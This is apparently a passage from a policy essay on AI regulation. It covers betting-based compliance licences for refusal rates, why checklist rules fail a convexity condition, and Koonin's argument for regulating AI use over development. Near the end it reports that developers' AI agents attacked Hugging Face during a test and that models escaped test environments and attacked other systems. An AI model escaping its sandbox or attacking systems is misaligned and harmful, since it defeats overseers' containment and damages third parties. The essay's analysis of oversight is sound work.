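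Suppose a model has to refuse more than 95% of dangerous requests. The developer pays €1 million for a licence, which starts at that value. Under one possible bet, each refusal in the test multiplies the value by 1.025 and each failure multiplies it by 0.525. For a model that refuses exactly 95% of requests, the expected change is zero. If a model fails one request in a test of 100, the licence ends up worth about €6 million, or the regulator's maximum if that is lower. If it fails ten, the licence is worth about €15,000. The developer can choose a larger or smaller stake, which also shows how confident it is.

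Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can design such a licence for a rule only if any random mixture of two models that break the rule also breaks it. (Mathematically, the set of non-compliant test results has to be closed and convex.) Checklists usually fail this condition. Suppose a model has to refuse at least 70% of requests about biological weapons and at least 70% of requests about cyberattacks. One model scores 95% and 55%, and another scores 55% and 95%. Neither complies, but a developer that sends each request to one of them at random scores 75% on both. A regulator that wanted to exclude this mixture would also have to exclude a single model that scored 75% on both tests.

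The regulator could set a minimum for the average of the two scores instead. The condition would then hold, but a high score on cyberattacks could make up for a poor one on biological weapons, which lawmakers may not accept. The regulator could also exclude all mixtures and accept that some compliant developers will stay away.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had to tell land birds from water birds. One often relied on the picture's background, which their rule discouraged. The better classifier's licence rose from a fee of 15 to the maximum of 250, while the other never earned back its fee. They did not test the method on leading AI models. More importantly, the bet needs a test result that both sides accept. It could back the claim that a model refuses dangerous requests, but not the claim that a research team looked hard enough for unknown dangers,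 because no score could settle it.

### Whether to regulate use instead

If much of AI development is hard to confirm, a regulator might do better to focus on how people use AI. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, makes the strongest case for separating development from use. He argues that nuclear inspections work because weapons programmes need large plants and rare materials, while AI models are software that anyone can copy in seconds. The methods are public and the chips are on sale, so no government can control AI development worldwide. A developer that found its country's rules intolerable could move abroad or publish its models. Rules for the use of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine are feasible, and many are already in force.

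The use of an AI system is often easier to inspect than its development. An official who visits a hospital can see which AI system it uses, compare the system's advice with what happened to patients, and order the hospital to stop using it. The official doesn't have to judge how hard the developer looked for dangers, and the hospital can't easily move to another country.

But Koonin overstates how invisible development is to a domestic regulator. He writes that nobody could distinguish a 70-billion-parameter model in training on a rented cloud cluster from a weather forecast. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. A run several times larger leaves bills and chip records that a regulator can request. His argument is much stronger against a global ban than against domestic inspection, a distinction he accepts. Besides rules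 on use, he wants American developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them under confidentiality rules to a government body that can also require safeguards. He warns, though, that such duties can turn into "compliance theater".

Rules on use also can't prevent harm that occurs before a model has users. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Frenkel and colleagues report that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems. A thief could steal a model before its release, and a developer's own staff could misuse it. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it required its strictest security for all work with its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities. It said that a significant number of its internal projects remained on hold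 until they met that standard. An inspector of hospitals or banks would have had no reason to visit those projects.
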